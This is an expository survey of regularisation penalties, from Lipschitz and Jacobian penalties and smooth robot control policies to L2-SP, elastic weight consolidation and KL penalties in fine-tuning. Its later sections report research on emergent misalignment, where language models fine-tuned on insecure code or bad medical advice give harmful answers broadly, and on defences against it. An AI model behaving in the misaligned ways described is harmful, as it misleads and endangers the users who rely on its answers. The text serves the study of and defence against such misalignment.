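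The penalty pushes the limits down, and the main loss pushes them up where the shapes need more flexibility. A limit fixed in advance is harder to get right. In one comparison, a limit of 1.4 per layer was enough for one pair of shapes but too tight for another.

Liu and colleagues also tried simpler penalties. Directly penalising the product of the matrix norms worked just as well in narrow networks but converged more slowly in wide ones, probably because each norm depends on a single row. When they penalised the logarithm of the product in a large network, one layer's limit was still falling after a week of training, because this penalty can decrease indefinitely.

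The units of the inputs also matter. A distance must change by 1 for each unit of movement away from the surface, so a bound on the whole network cannot fall below 1 without distorting the shape. Liu and colleagues multiplied the spatial coordinates by 100, so the network needs a slope of only 0.01 with respect to the scaled coordinates. The penalty can then restrict the network's response to the latent code.

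Their clearest measurements come from a network that reconstructs handwritten digits:

| Penalty | Mean squared size of the Jacobian | Largest squared size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.021 | 23.7 |
| Squared weights | 1.020 | 21.2 |
| Absolute weights | 1.016 | 17.4 |
| Product of learned limits | 1.009 | 9.4 |

The penalty hardly changed the average slope but considerably reduced the steepest slope. When an attack changed each entry of the latent code by 0.05, the output changed by an average of 0.03 with the penalty and 0.06 without it.

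A smoother response also makes a code easier to find. In another test, Liu and colleagues deleted the right half of each chair in a set and used gradient descent to find a code that fitted the remaining points. The average error of the completed chairs, measured by the Chamfer distance between point sets, fell from 0.0343 to 0.0013.

The extra step slowed training on a small two-dimensional task by about 13%, from 265.83 to 229.95 passes over the data per second. It adds no computation after training, because one can store the scaled weights and use them in an ordinary network.

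Smoothness does not make the intermediate shapes meaningful. The network's gradual blends between two animals were not always realistic animals. The product penalty also may not be the best choice for related tasks. *SNF-ROM* (Puri, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) used both this penalty and a squared-weight penalty to smooth networks that represent fluid flows and other physical fields, and reports that a strong squared-weight penalty consistently gave the best results. Its networks use sine activations, where larger weights directly produce faster oscillations.

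### Asking for a response of constant size

Liu's penalty never objects to a response that is too small. Path-length regularisation does. Karras, Laine and colleagues introduced it in 2020 for StyleGAN2, a GAN that generates images from a latent code w. If J is the Jacobian of the image with respect to w, and y is an image of random noise, the auxiliary loss is the average of

(‖Jᵀy‖ − a)²

over random codes and noise images. The target a is a running average of the lengths ‖Jᵀy‖ seen so far in training. One backward pass gives Jᵀy, as in the random-projection estimate of a Jacobian's size.

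With a = 2, lengths of 0 and 4 both give a penalty of 4, while a length of 2 gives no penalty. The loss is lowest when a step of fixed size in the latent code changes the image by the same amount, regardless of the code or the direction of the step. The gradient penalty for Wasserstein GANs also has a target above zero, but that target is 1 for theoretical reasons. The right length is unknown here, so the network's own average length is used as the target.

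That choice means the penalty would fall to zero if the generator ignored w completely, because every length, and therefore the average, would be zero. Only the main loss prevents this, by requiring varied and realistic images. The penalty also acts only on sampled codes, so it doesn't guarantee smoothness at other codes. Karras and colleagues found that the smoother generator made it easier to recover the code behind a given image. Diffusion models have since replaced GANs in most image generation.

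### Penalties on a robot's actions

A learned robot controller, or policy, is a network that turns a state, such as joint angles and speeds, into an action, such as motor commands. Reinforcement learning trains the policy by trial and error to maximize its total reward, called the return. The main loss falls as the expected return rises.

Such training often produces policies that switch rapidly between extreme actions. This may do no harm in a simulation, but real motors overheat or cannot keep up with the commands. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) reports the problem even in a one-dimensional task where the best action equals the distance to the goal. The trained policies behaved almost like an on–off switch and oscillated around the goal.

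Their method, CAPS, adds two terms to the main loss:

λ_T × ‖π(s) − π(s′)‖ + λ_S × ‖π(s) − π(s̄)‖

Here π(s) is the action in state s, s′ is the next state, and s̄ is s plus random noise. The first term penalises changes between successive actions, and the second penalises different actions in similar states.

The researchers tested CAPS on a small drone that had to follow a pilot's commands. Neuroflight, in the table, is an earlier learned controller whose designers tried to make control smooth by using an elaborate reward. The conventional controller is not a neural network.

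| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 5.01 | 8.07 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 |
| Successive-action term only | 7.82 | 7.59 |
| Similar-state term only | 14.85 | 4.59 |
| CAPS, both terms | 9.28 | 4.86 |

CAPS used 79% less current than Neuroflight but had a 79% larger tracking error. All the trained CAPS policies, enough for ten drones, were safe to fly, whereas only a handful of Neuroflight's had been. The two methods also used different rewards, so the penalty may not be the only reason for these differences. The conventional controller tracked best and used far less current than Neuroflight, which makes Neuroflight a weak baseline for power use.

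In simulations, the effect of CAPS on reward depended on the task. It lowered the average reward for swinging up a pendulum under three of the four training algorithms, but raised it for a four-legged walker under all four.

Filtering the network's output actions can impair control, though it seems simpler. A policy trained without the filter can overcompensate for the delay it adds, and Mysore and colleagues saw one filter cause a complete loss of control. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) adds that filters considerably weaken a robot's response to disturbances.

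### Gradient penalties for walking robots

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, penalised the slope of the policy itself. Their auxiliary loss is the average of

‖∇ₛ log π(a|s)‖²

over states and actions from the robot's own trials, where π(a|s) is the probability density of action a in state s. For a single action drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and fixed standard deviation σ, the slope inside the norm is (a − μ)μ′/σ². Since the average of (a − μ)² is σ², the average penalty is (μ′/σ)². It therefore acts on how fast the typical action changes with the state.

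Chen and colleagues began with a limit on the steepest slope over all states. They then replaced the maximum slope with an average and the limit with a penalty that has a fixed coefficient, so the method does not enforce a constraint, despite its name. They compared it in simulation with other ways of smoothing a humanoid's walk. Jitter is the third derivative of the actions with respect to time.

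| Smoothing | Action jitter | Energy | Task return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.19 | 42.68 | 28.87 |
| Low-pass filter | 7.86 | 32.83 | 24.98 |
| Rewards for smooth motion | 5.74 | 25.92 | 26.56 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.001 | 3.69 | 27.09 | 26.32 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.002 | 3.21 | 24.57 | 26.03 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.005 | 2.10 | 26.24 | 23.92 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.17 | 5.89 | 16.11 |

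At λ = 0.002, jitter fell by 92% and energy use by 42%, while the return fell by 10%. At λ = 0.01, the robot's joints moved at about a quarter of their previous speed. The policy was very smooth but no longer followed commands well, which is a milder form of the constant function's defect.

The penalty also has to cover every input the policy can react to. These policies received past observations as well as the current one. When Chen and colleagues penalised only the slope with respect to the current observation, jitter was 7.16 instead of 3.21.

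The same coefficient, 0.002, worked on four real humanoid robots, which walked on smooth, soft and rough ground. The tests did not include running or jumping. The method is still used, for example in the humanoid controller of *DAMP* (2026). Like other slope penalties, it takes extra computation, as *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) notes. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Shin, Cha and colleagues, 2025) used spectral normalisation instead.

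### Which smoothing method costs least

A bound on the whole network can make a robot perform much worse. In *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies*, Christmann, Luo and colleagues (2024) trained a robot hand to turn a cube. Liu's product penalty reduced the return from 5,025 to 1,213. Normalising the spectral norm of the output layer reduced it to 166 and left almost no high-frequency movement, which suggests that the hand barely moved.

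Christmann and colleagues' best method combined a layer that adjusts its own Lipschitz constant with L2C2, a penalty that compares each state with points on the way to the next one. They report that control was 26.8% smoother and that return fell by at most 2.8%. Those figures exclude two of the eight tasks. In one of the excluded tasks, a simulated moon landing, return fell from 170 to −281.

More recent evidence favours penalising only successive actions. In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that a penalty on similar states restricts the policy in every direction, including those in which a good policy has to respond strongly, while a penalty on successive actions restricts it only in the direction the robot is moving.

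Ahn and colleagues proved that this narrower penalty gives some protection against sensor noise, although researchers had assumed it gives none. Suppose two states can lead to the same next state, and the policy's actions are 1 and 3 in those two states and 2 in the next. The average squared change between successive actions is 1. Two of the earlier states drawn at random, with replacement, have actions that differ by 2 half the time, so the average squared difference is 2. Their theorem is that this second average can never be more than twice the first. Lowering the penalty therefore also brings the actions closer together in states that share a next state. Ahn and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that nearby states usually share one, though their experiments support it.

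Their method, CATS, raises the coefficient steadily from zero to λ during training, so the policy can learn the task before it has to become smooth. The table shows their results for two simulated walking robots, with the same training algorithm throughout. The smoothness score is an average frequency of the actions, weighted by amplitude, so a lower score means smoother actions. Grad-CAPS penalises changes in the difference between successive actions. ASAP, from *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026), pulls each action towards a prediction made from the previous state. LipsNet++ combines a Jacobian penalty with a filter inside the network.

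| Method | Four-legged robot: return | Score | Two-legged robot: return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 3,656 | 2.286 | 4,189 | 1.268 |
| CAPS | 3,482 | 2.264 | 4,651 | 1.178 |
| L2C2 | 2,927 | 2.276 | 4,413 | 1.081 |
| Grad-CAPS | 3,609 | 1.940 | 4,381 | 0.905 |
| ASAP | 3,588 | 1.383 | 4,466 | 0.795 |
| LipsNet++ | 4,283 | 2.264 | 4,419 | 1.093 |
| CATS | 4,251 | 0.557 | 4,714 | 0.419 |

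Across five tasks and two training algorithms, CATS had the best smoothness score in nine of ten comparisons, and its average return was never below that of the unsmoothed policy. Returns varied by several hundred points between runs, so the gains in return are uncertain, but the gains in smoothness are much larger than the variation.

Other work changes where the penalty enters training. *DAMPER* (2026) prioritises the return by adjusting the smoothness gradient according to its direction and size relative to the main gradient, much as gradient surgery does. *POISE* (2026) regularises the critic instead of the policy. The critic is a second network that estimates future reward, and its slope gives the direction in which to change the policy's actions.

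### Tasks that need abrupt reactions

Some tasks require a steep response. If a gripper must go from closed (0) to fully open (1) when a contact sensor's reading rises from 0 to 0.01, the policy's slope must reach at least 100. Multiplying the reading by 100 before it enters the network reduces the necessary slope to 1, just as Liu and colleagues rescaled their coordinates. The effect of a single slope limit for all inputs therefore depends on the units of each input. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) notes that earlier humanoid work typically used the same limit in every direction, mainly to stop oscillations, and proposes bounds that depend on the task.

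Too much smoothing can also prevent small corrections. *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* (2025) varied the weight λ of a penalty on incoherent actions in a furniture-assembly task. Movements became steadily smoother as λ increased, but the success rate rose at first and then fell.

The strongest evidence of harm comes from *Athena-WBC*, in which Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 80-kilogram humanoid in simulation to imitate recorded human movements. The policy kept failing at some movements with rapid changes of direction, even when it trained only on the movements it had failed. Jiang and colleagues attribute this partly to reward terms that punish effort and fast changes in action, which discourage forceful movements the robot could physically perform.

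Jiang and colleagues trained a specialist policy for these movements without the smoothness terms. They kept the penalties for breaking physical limits, such as maximum torque, and used auxiliary losses on the policy to make it smooth. The complete system, which also included a specialist for balance, recovered more of the failed movements. Several things changed at once, so this result does not isolate the effect of the smoothness terms. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that a rival system, OmniTrack, learned many fast movements with a single policy after its developers corrected the recordings to make them physically possible. When Jiang and colleagues tried a similar correction on their own robot, it did not reliably solve the hardest movements.

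The form of the penalty matters in such tasks. Consider two sequences of actions, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0, 1, 0, 1. Every step has size 1, so a penalty on squared successive changes gives both sequences a total of 3. Grad-CAPS instead penalizes changes between successive steps. The steps of the first sequence are 1, 1, 1, so its penalty is 0. The steps of the second are 1, −1, 1, which change by −2 and then 2, so squaring the changes gives a penalty of 4 + 4 = 8. Grad-CAPS thus allows fast, steady movement while still discouraging shaking, although both methods penalize the sudden start of a movement.

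Barbara and colleagues (2024) found in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* that policies with small Lipschitz bounds withstood disturbances, noise and deliberate attacks much better than unconstrained ones. Less conservative bounds and more expressive layers gave finer control over the trade-off between robustness and performance than spectral normalisation did.

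### Setting the strength of a rule after training

With an ordinary penalty, changing λ requires retraining the model. *Controlling Neural Networks with Rule Representations* (Seo, Arık and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepCTRL, which uses an auxiliary loss to measure how badly the output breaks a rule. DeepCTRL makes the strength of this loss an input that the user can set after training.

The network has two encoders, each of which turns the input into a list of numbers. One list, z_r, is meant to carry information about the rule, and the other, z_d, information from the data. A setting α between 0 and 1 multiplies the first list by α and the second by 1 − α. The rest of the network receives both lists and produces the output. The same α also weights the losses:

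α × (rule loss) + ρ(1 − α) × (main loss)

The constant ρ is the rule loss divided by the main loss before training starts, so neither loss dominates merely because of its units. Training draws a new α for each batch, which teaches the network to behave differently at different settings. About four-fifths of the draws fall below 0.1 or above 0.9, so that the network's behavior at the two extremes becomes clearly distinct. The user picks α after training.

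Seo and colleagues tested this on a double pendulum with friction, where the network predicts the next position and speed. The rule is that energy cannot rise, and the rule loss is the amount by which the predicted energy exceeds the current energy. Raising α made the predictions satisfy the rule more often, and the prediction error was lowest at an intermediate α. At every α, DeepCTRL had a lower error and satisfied the rule more often than a network trained on the main loss alone. Networks trained with a fixed λ of 0.01, 0.1 or 1 had errors similar to or higher than DeepCTRL's lowest, and none satisfied the rule as often as DeepCTRL could.

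The setting α gives control in the sense defined above only if the output changes gradually with α. The loss does not limit how quickly the output changes with α, and training rarely uses values from the middle of the range, so the output there depends on how the network interpolates. A high α also does not guarantee that the rule holds.

Rules can, however, specify the direction of a response, which smoothness does not. For the rule that sales rise when the price falls, training can compare the predicted sales of an item with those of a copy at a slightly lower price, and penalise the network if the second prediction is not higher. A Lipschitz limit would restrict how much predicted sales change, but not whether they rise or fall.

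## Penalties that keep a fine-tuned model near its starting point

Fine-tuning takes a network that already works and trains it further on a new, usually smaller dataset. An ordinary squared-weight penalty suits this poorly, because it pulls every weight towards zero, including those that store what the network learned earlier. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, changed the reference point. Their penalty, L2-SP (SP stands for "starting point"), gives the objective

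main loss + (λ/2)‖w − w⁰‖² + (β/2)‖v‖²

Here w⁰ holds the pretrained weights and w their current values. The vector v holds the weights of any new layer, such as an output layer for new classes. These weights have no pretrained values, so their penalty still pulls them towards zero.

Suppose pretraining left the toy model at (3, 0), and fine-tuning uses the example with input (1, 2) and target 5:

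| | Weights | Prediction for (1, 2), target 5 | Prediction for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Ordinary penalty, λ = 1 | (0.83, 1.67) | 4.17 | 0.83 |
| L2-SP, λ = 1 | (3.33, 0.67) | 4.67 | 3.33 |

The ordinary penalty changes the prediction for (1, 0) from 3 to 0.83, even though the new data don't include that input. L2-SP keeps the prediction close to 3. As λ goes to zero, the L2-SP solution approaches (3.4, 0.8), which is also where plain gradient descent from (3, 0) stops.

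Li, Grandvalet and Davoine use a quadratic approximation to explain the difference between L2-SP and the ordinary penalty. Along a direction in which the new main loss has curvature h, L2-SP moves the weights a fraction λ/(h + λ) of the way from the new optimum back to their pretrained values. Where h is zero, the new task does not depend on that direction, so L2-SP leaves the weights at their pretrained values along it, while the ordinary penalty shrinks them to zero.

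They fine-tuned a ResNet-101 image classifier on four small collections of photographs. To measure forgetting, they put the original output layer back afterwards and tested the network on its old task:

| New task | New-task accuracy, ordinary penalty | New-task accuracy, L2-SP | Old-task loss in points, ordinary penalty | Old-task loss in points, L2-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 79.6% | 84.2% | 24.1 | 5.3 |
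| Dog breeds | 81.4% | 85.1% | 14.1 | 4.7 |
| Objects, 30 images per class | 81.5% | 83.5% | 15.4 | 4.2 |
| Objects, 60 images per class | 85.3% | 86.4% | 16.9 | 3.6 |

L2-SP did better on both tasks every time and added less than 1% to the computation. On the object photographs, its advantage on the new task shrank from 2.0 to 1.1 points when the training data doubled. These networks are outdated, but the idea of pulling weights towards their pretrained values instead of towards zero survives, less visibly, in LoRA, which developers now often use to fine-tune language models. LoRA freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small low-rank adapter, whose output the model adds to theirs. The adapter has no effect at the start, so ordinary weight decay on it pulls the model back towards its pretrained state.

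### Elastic weight consolidation

L2-SP treats all pretrained weights as equally worth keeping. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, had already proposed a penalty that does not. Their method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), trains on a new task B after an old task A by minimising

loss on B + Σ (λ/2)·Fᵢ·(θᵢ − θᵢᴬ)²

where θᵢᴬ is the value of weight i after task A and Fᵢ is its estimated importance. They compare the penalty to a set of springs that are stiffer for the weights that matter more to task A.

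Fᵢ comes from the Fisher information and is the squared derivative, with respect to weight i, of the log probability of the network's own outputs, averaged over task A's inputs. Near a minimum, it equals the curvature of task A's loss along that weight. The penalty therefore roughly approximates task A's loss, so training can take task A into account without its data.

In a test on handwritten digits, each task shuffled the pixels in a different fixed order. Plain gradient descent learned each new task and forgot the old ones. When a penalty held every weight equally strongly to its old value, the network forgot less but could not learn the second task properly. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which holds the weights most important to earlier tasks more strongly, learned the new tasks and retained the old ones. On Atari games, where a total score of 10 means human level on all ten games,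 ordinary training never got above 1. EWC learned several games in sequence but scored less than ten separate networks would have.

One reason may be that the importance estimates are too confident. Kirkpatrick and colleagues added noise only to combinations of weights that the estimate rated as irrelevant. This should not have changed the game score, but the score fell as much as when the noise was merely larger for unimportant weights. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, again found much less forgetting, with slightly slower learning of new tasks.

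Li, Grandvalet and Davoine also tried adding importance weights to L2-SP. This reduced the drop in old-task performance only slightly, to between 3.2 and 4.9 points, and did not improve accuracy on the new tasks. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) adapts EWC to language models, treating safe behaviour as the old task.

### Weight distance and behavioural distance

A penalty can also ignore the weights and measure how far the outputs have moved. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the starting model gives answer y the probability p(y) and the fine-tuned model gives it q(y), the divergence is

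KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y)·ln(p(y)/q(y))

It is zero when the two models agree and grows without limit as q drops towards zero for an answer that is likely under p. Some methods swap p and q.

An example with two weights, a and b, shows how much the choice of distance matters. Let the model answer "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where

z = 50a + 0.01b

and let both weights start at zero.

| | Change a from 0 to 0.1 | Change b from 0 to 10 |
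|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" | 50% to 99.3% | 50% to 52.5% |
| L2-SP penalty, λ = 1 | 0.005 | 50 |
| EWC penalty, λ = 1 | 3.13 | 0.00125 |
| KL divergence | 1.81 | 0.00125 |

L2-SP penalises the harmless change 10,000 times as heavily as the one that transforms the model's behaviour. EWC correctly gives the harmless change the smaller penalty. The EWC penalty approximates the KL divergence near the starting point. It matches the KL divergence for the harmless change, which alters behaviour only slightly, but is about 70% too high for the other change.

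Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested which measure of distance between the original and fine-tuned models predicts forgetting. They trained a small network on digits and pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different output distributions solved the new task. The KL divergence between the two models on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Importance-weighted distance between the weights explained 58%, and the sum of absolute weight changes explained 34%. In language models with 3 billion parameters, KL divergence explained 71%.

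KL penalties are common in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a second model scores the language model's answers. Training maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence from a reference model

because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a model trained on the learned reward alone may exploit its errors. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge, since it limits the damage a faulty reward can do but does not correct the reward. It also points to recent large training runs for reasoning that succeeded without the term.

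Reinforcement learning can limit forgetting even without a KL penalty. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) removed the penalty and found about the same balance of learning and forgetting, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. It attributes the low forgetting to training on the model's own outputs, and reports that KL divergence and forgetting were not always linked. Shenfeld and colleagues also used no KL penalty in their reinforcement learning runs, and argue that training on a model's own outputs keeps the divergence small anyway. An explicit penalty therefore matters most in supervised fine-tuning, where the answers come from another source.

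### Defences against emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that language models fine-tuned to write code with hidden security flaws also gave harmful answers to unrelated everyday questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is a problem for companies that let customers fine-tune their models, because a narrow dataset can have broad effects that are hard to predict from reading it.

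Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared five defences that such a company could build into fine-tuning. Two are penalties on distance from the original model. The first is λ times the KL divergence on the training data. The second, LDIFS, is λ times the squared distance between the two models' internal activations. The other three work differently:

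- Persona vectors add an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that the weights have less reason to learn it.
- Inoculation prompting instructs the model to be evil during training and drops the instruction afterwards.
- Interleaving mixes in ordinary instruction data. The best version selects answers that misaligned models find much less probable than the original model does, and leaves out refusals.

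They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on four datasets of subtly harmful answers, covering code, law, medicine and security. The first two columns below average the results over these datasets. Bad answers in the training domain count as successful learning, because a defence should not stop the model from learning a narrow behaviour. The last two columns show results on two harmless tasks: arithmetic with redefined operators, and questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers.

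| Training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Bad answers in the training domain | Redefined arithmetic, first level | Faroese questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8% | 35.7% | 30.0% | 41.6% |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0% | 44.6% |
| LDIFS, λ = 1 | 18.8% | 36.0% | 29.4% | 39.5% |
| Persona vectors | 0.8% | 22.8% | 34.9% | 48.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 34.6% | 43.0% |
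| Selective interleaving | 1.0% | 36.3% | 36.1% | 40.3% |

The KL penalty cut general misalignment by 90–92% on every dataset, while LDIFS had almost no effect at the chosen coefficient. But the KL penalty also halved learning in the training domain and prevented the model from learning the redefined arithmetic. The redefined answers contradict the original model's confident predictions, so learning them requires a large divergence from that model. The penalty did not impede learning in Faroese, where the model had also scored 0% before fine-tuning, so a low initial score is not enough to predict whether the penalty will impede learning. When a smaller model learned school mathematics by reinforcement learning, the penalty reduced accuracy from 90.7% to 87.7%.

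Most of these scores come from single runs. Kaczér and colleagues conclude that selective interleaving is the best defence overall, and their figures strongly support this. It needs only 5% more data, though the model trained with it gave less coherent answers than the model trained with the KL penalty.

*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) also reports that an explicit KL penalty reduces alignment drift during supervised fine-tuning. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) varied the penalty coefficient λ for a model that was picking up malicious behaviour from another model's outputs. Raising λ from 0.5 to 5 lowered the share of misaligned answers from 26.3% to 3.6%, but task accuracy fell from 99.2% to 87.6%.

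### Penalising only part of the change

A KL penalty resists every change in the outputs, wanted or not. Several methods from 2026 penalise only the changes that seem dangerous. The same study of subliminal learning monitors one internal direction associated with the unwanted trait, and penalises the model only when its value along that direction leaves a band around the original value. Misaligned answers fell from 29.6% to 6.5% with no loss of accuracy, although results varied considerably between runs. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) penalises the squared movement along a safety direction but not movement perpendicular to it. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) keeps the KL penalty but applies it only to the tokens that matter most for safety.

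Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, give the most detailed account of such a penalty. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a large set of features, and looked for features that changed when an 8-billion-parameter Llama model became misaligned. They kept 20 that passed a causal test: strengthening the change in the original model produced misalignment, and reversing it in the misaligned model reduced misalignment. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

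max(0, current activation − original activation)²

If the original activation is 2, the penalty is 0 for a current value of 1.5 and 1 for a current value of 3. For features that fall with misalignment, the penalty applies only when the activation drops below its original value.

Across six kinds of bad advice or code, the penalty cut general misalignment by an average of 93%. It also reduced learning of the narrow task by 4% in relative terms and raised the share of incoherent answers by 2.7 percentage points. It did better than a KL penalty at similar levels of task learning.

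When Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned for several passes over the data, misalignment gradually returned even at high λ. Freezing all the later layers did not prevent this, and a new search found other features in the same layer that could produce the behaviour. A penalty on 20 features does not stop training from using others, just as a slope penalty at the training examples does not stop a function from being steep between them.

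### Why the general solution wins

A model trained only on bad medical advice becomes bad in general, even though giving bad advice only on medicine would fit the data too. To investigate why, Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, set out to train a model that is bad only on medicine and compare it with the generally bad one.

After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice from other fields did not remove the general misalignment while keeping the bad medical advice. The model still became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad. When the share of bad data was low enough to prevent general misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

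A KL penalty made it possible to train a model to give bad medical advice without making it misaligned more generally. For each medical example, the researchers generated a parallel one in another field, such as finance, with both a good and a bad answer. They then trained the model to reduce both the main loss on the bad medical advice and the KL divergence from the original chat model on the non-medical examples. The trained model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. The penalty probably did not prevent the model from learning to give bad medical advice because, unlike Kaczér and colleagues, the researchers did not apply it to the data that the model was supposed to learn from.

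The penalty coefficient had to be high. At lower values, the model could appear misaligned only in the fine-tuning domain, but scaling up its fine-tuned weights brought general misalignment back, so the model had learned the general solution and training had only suppressed it.

Turner and colleagues then made three measurements to compare narrow and general solutions in three forms: a single vector added to the activations of one layer, a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter.

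For the first, they multiplied each solution by a range of factors and recorded the loss on the medical training data. The narrow solution typically needed a larger norm to reach its lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the general solution's.

For the second, they replaced the fine-tuned weights x with

√(1 − ε²)·x + ε·y

where y is random noise at right angles to x. The loss of the narrow solution rose faster as ε increased.

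Finally, they took the narrow solution, removed the KL penalty and continued training. It turned back into the general one.

The general solution thus needs a smaller change in the weights but causes a larger change in behaviour. Its KL divergence from the chat model was about twice as large, on both medical and general questions. This is the same effect as in the two-weight example, but in a language model. It may also explain why a KL penalty computed only on the training data was enough to suppress general misalignment in the experiments by Kaczér and colleagues.

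In the discussion below the post, a team member suggested a reason for the narrow solution's higher loss. A narrow solution has to recognise medical questions, and the standard loss penalises rare misses heavily. For example, a general model that always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9 would have an average loss of 0.11. A narrow model that gives it 0.95 on 95% of questions but 0.01 on the rest would have an average loss of 0.28, even though its average probability is slightly higher. The team had not yet tested this explanation.

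### What a preference for small weights can explain

A solution with both a lower main loss and a smaller norm than another also has a lower penalised objective for every λ. A small-weight penalty on the adapter could therefore never give the narrow solution the lower objective. L2-SP would not help either, because the adapter's size already measures the distance from the chat model. This case shows that the solution with the smallest weights is not always the one the developers intended.

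It does not show that a preference for small weights causes emergent misalignment. The general solution also fits the training data better, so the main loss alone would favour it. Explicit weight decay is often too weak to matter in such experiments. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used AdamW with λ = 0.01 and a peak learning rate of 0.0001 for one pass over 4,100 examples. Even if each example had its own training step, decay would have shrunk a weight by at most 0.4%. Any preference for small changes must come mostly from starting at zero and training briefly. An experiment that varied only the penalty on the adapter's norm would be more informative.

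The timing of misalignment also fits poorly with the idea that fine-tuning finds the general solution because it is closest to the starting model. If that were the reason, misalignment should appear as the model learns the task. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models learning to write insecure code had completed 93% of their task learning, on average, before misalignment appeared. In five of seven cases, stopping early avoided misalignment entirely and kept at least 90% of task performance.

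The type of fine-tuning matters too. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on insecure code and found broad misalignment with a LoRA adapter but not when all the weights could change. The norm comparisons by Turner and colleagues all come from adapters or single vectors, so they don't cover training that changes all the weights.

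Calling this solution "general" may overstate how widely it applies. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each test question lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. The further away the question was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. The internal directions for misalignment learned from medical and financial advice were similar, but in one model those from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated. The finding that the general solution has the smaller norm comes from medical advice, so it may not hold for insecure code, where researchers first saw emergent misalignment.
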